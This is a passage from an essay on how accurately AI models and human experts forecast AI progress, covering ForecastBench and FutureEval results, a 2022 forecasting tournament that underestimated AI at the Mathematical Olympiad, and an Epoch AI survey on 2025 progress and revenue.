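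The predicted dates also look late partly because the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a model predicts 2029 for two discoveries, and one happens in 2025 and the other in 2033. Its errors cancel out, but only the first discovery can appear in the test, so the model looks too pessimistic.

AI does much better on ordinary questions about current events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models were probably as accurate as superforecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

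These tests used newer AI models than most of those Wu and colleagues examined, and none of the six was from the generation that proved the famous theorems. For now, a funder could reasonably ask an AI model which of four methods looks most promising, but should be much more careful about asking whether a project will succeed by 2028.

### Capability or effects

The mathematical surprises of 2026 fit an older pattern of forecasters underestimating AI. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how they did on the first 38 questions to be settled. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%. AI achieved it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated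 AI on three other tests of knowledge and reasoning. Four errors in the same direction are better evidence of bias than one, but they are not independent, because the same improvements in AI lie behind them.

The same people were too optimistic about physical technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Neither technology involves AI, but drugs and laboratory robots also depend on physical work, permits and money.

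Forecasters do not always underestimate AI's capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, most of whom followed AI closely and expected it to advance fast. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were less accurate about AI's effects in the world. They underestimated the annualised revenue of three leading AI companies at the end of 2025, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

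Experts therefore clearly misjudged AI's capability, at least in mathematics. We don't yet know whether they also misjudged its effects on science, because LEAP's forecasts for papers and drugs cover 2027 at the earliest. Those questions also measure progress only indirectly, through words in abstracts and sales of medicines. The Riemann proof is a good reason to raise estimates of what AI can work out without experiments, but a much weaker reason to expect AI-designed cures sooner, because the experts misjudged how fast AI would learn to prove theorems, not how long it takes to test a drug.
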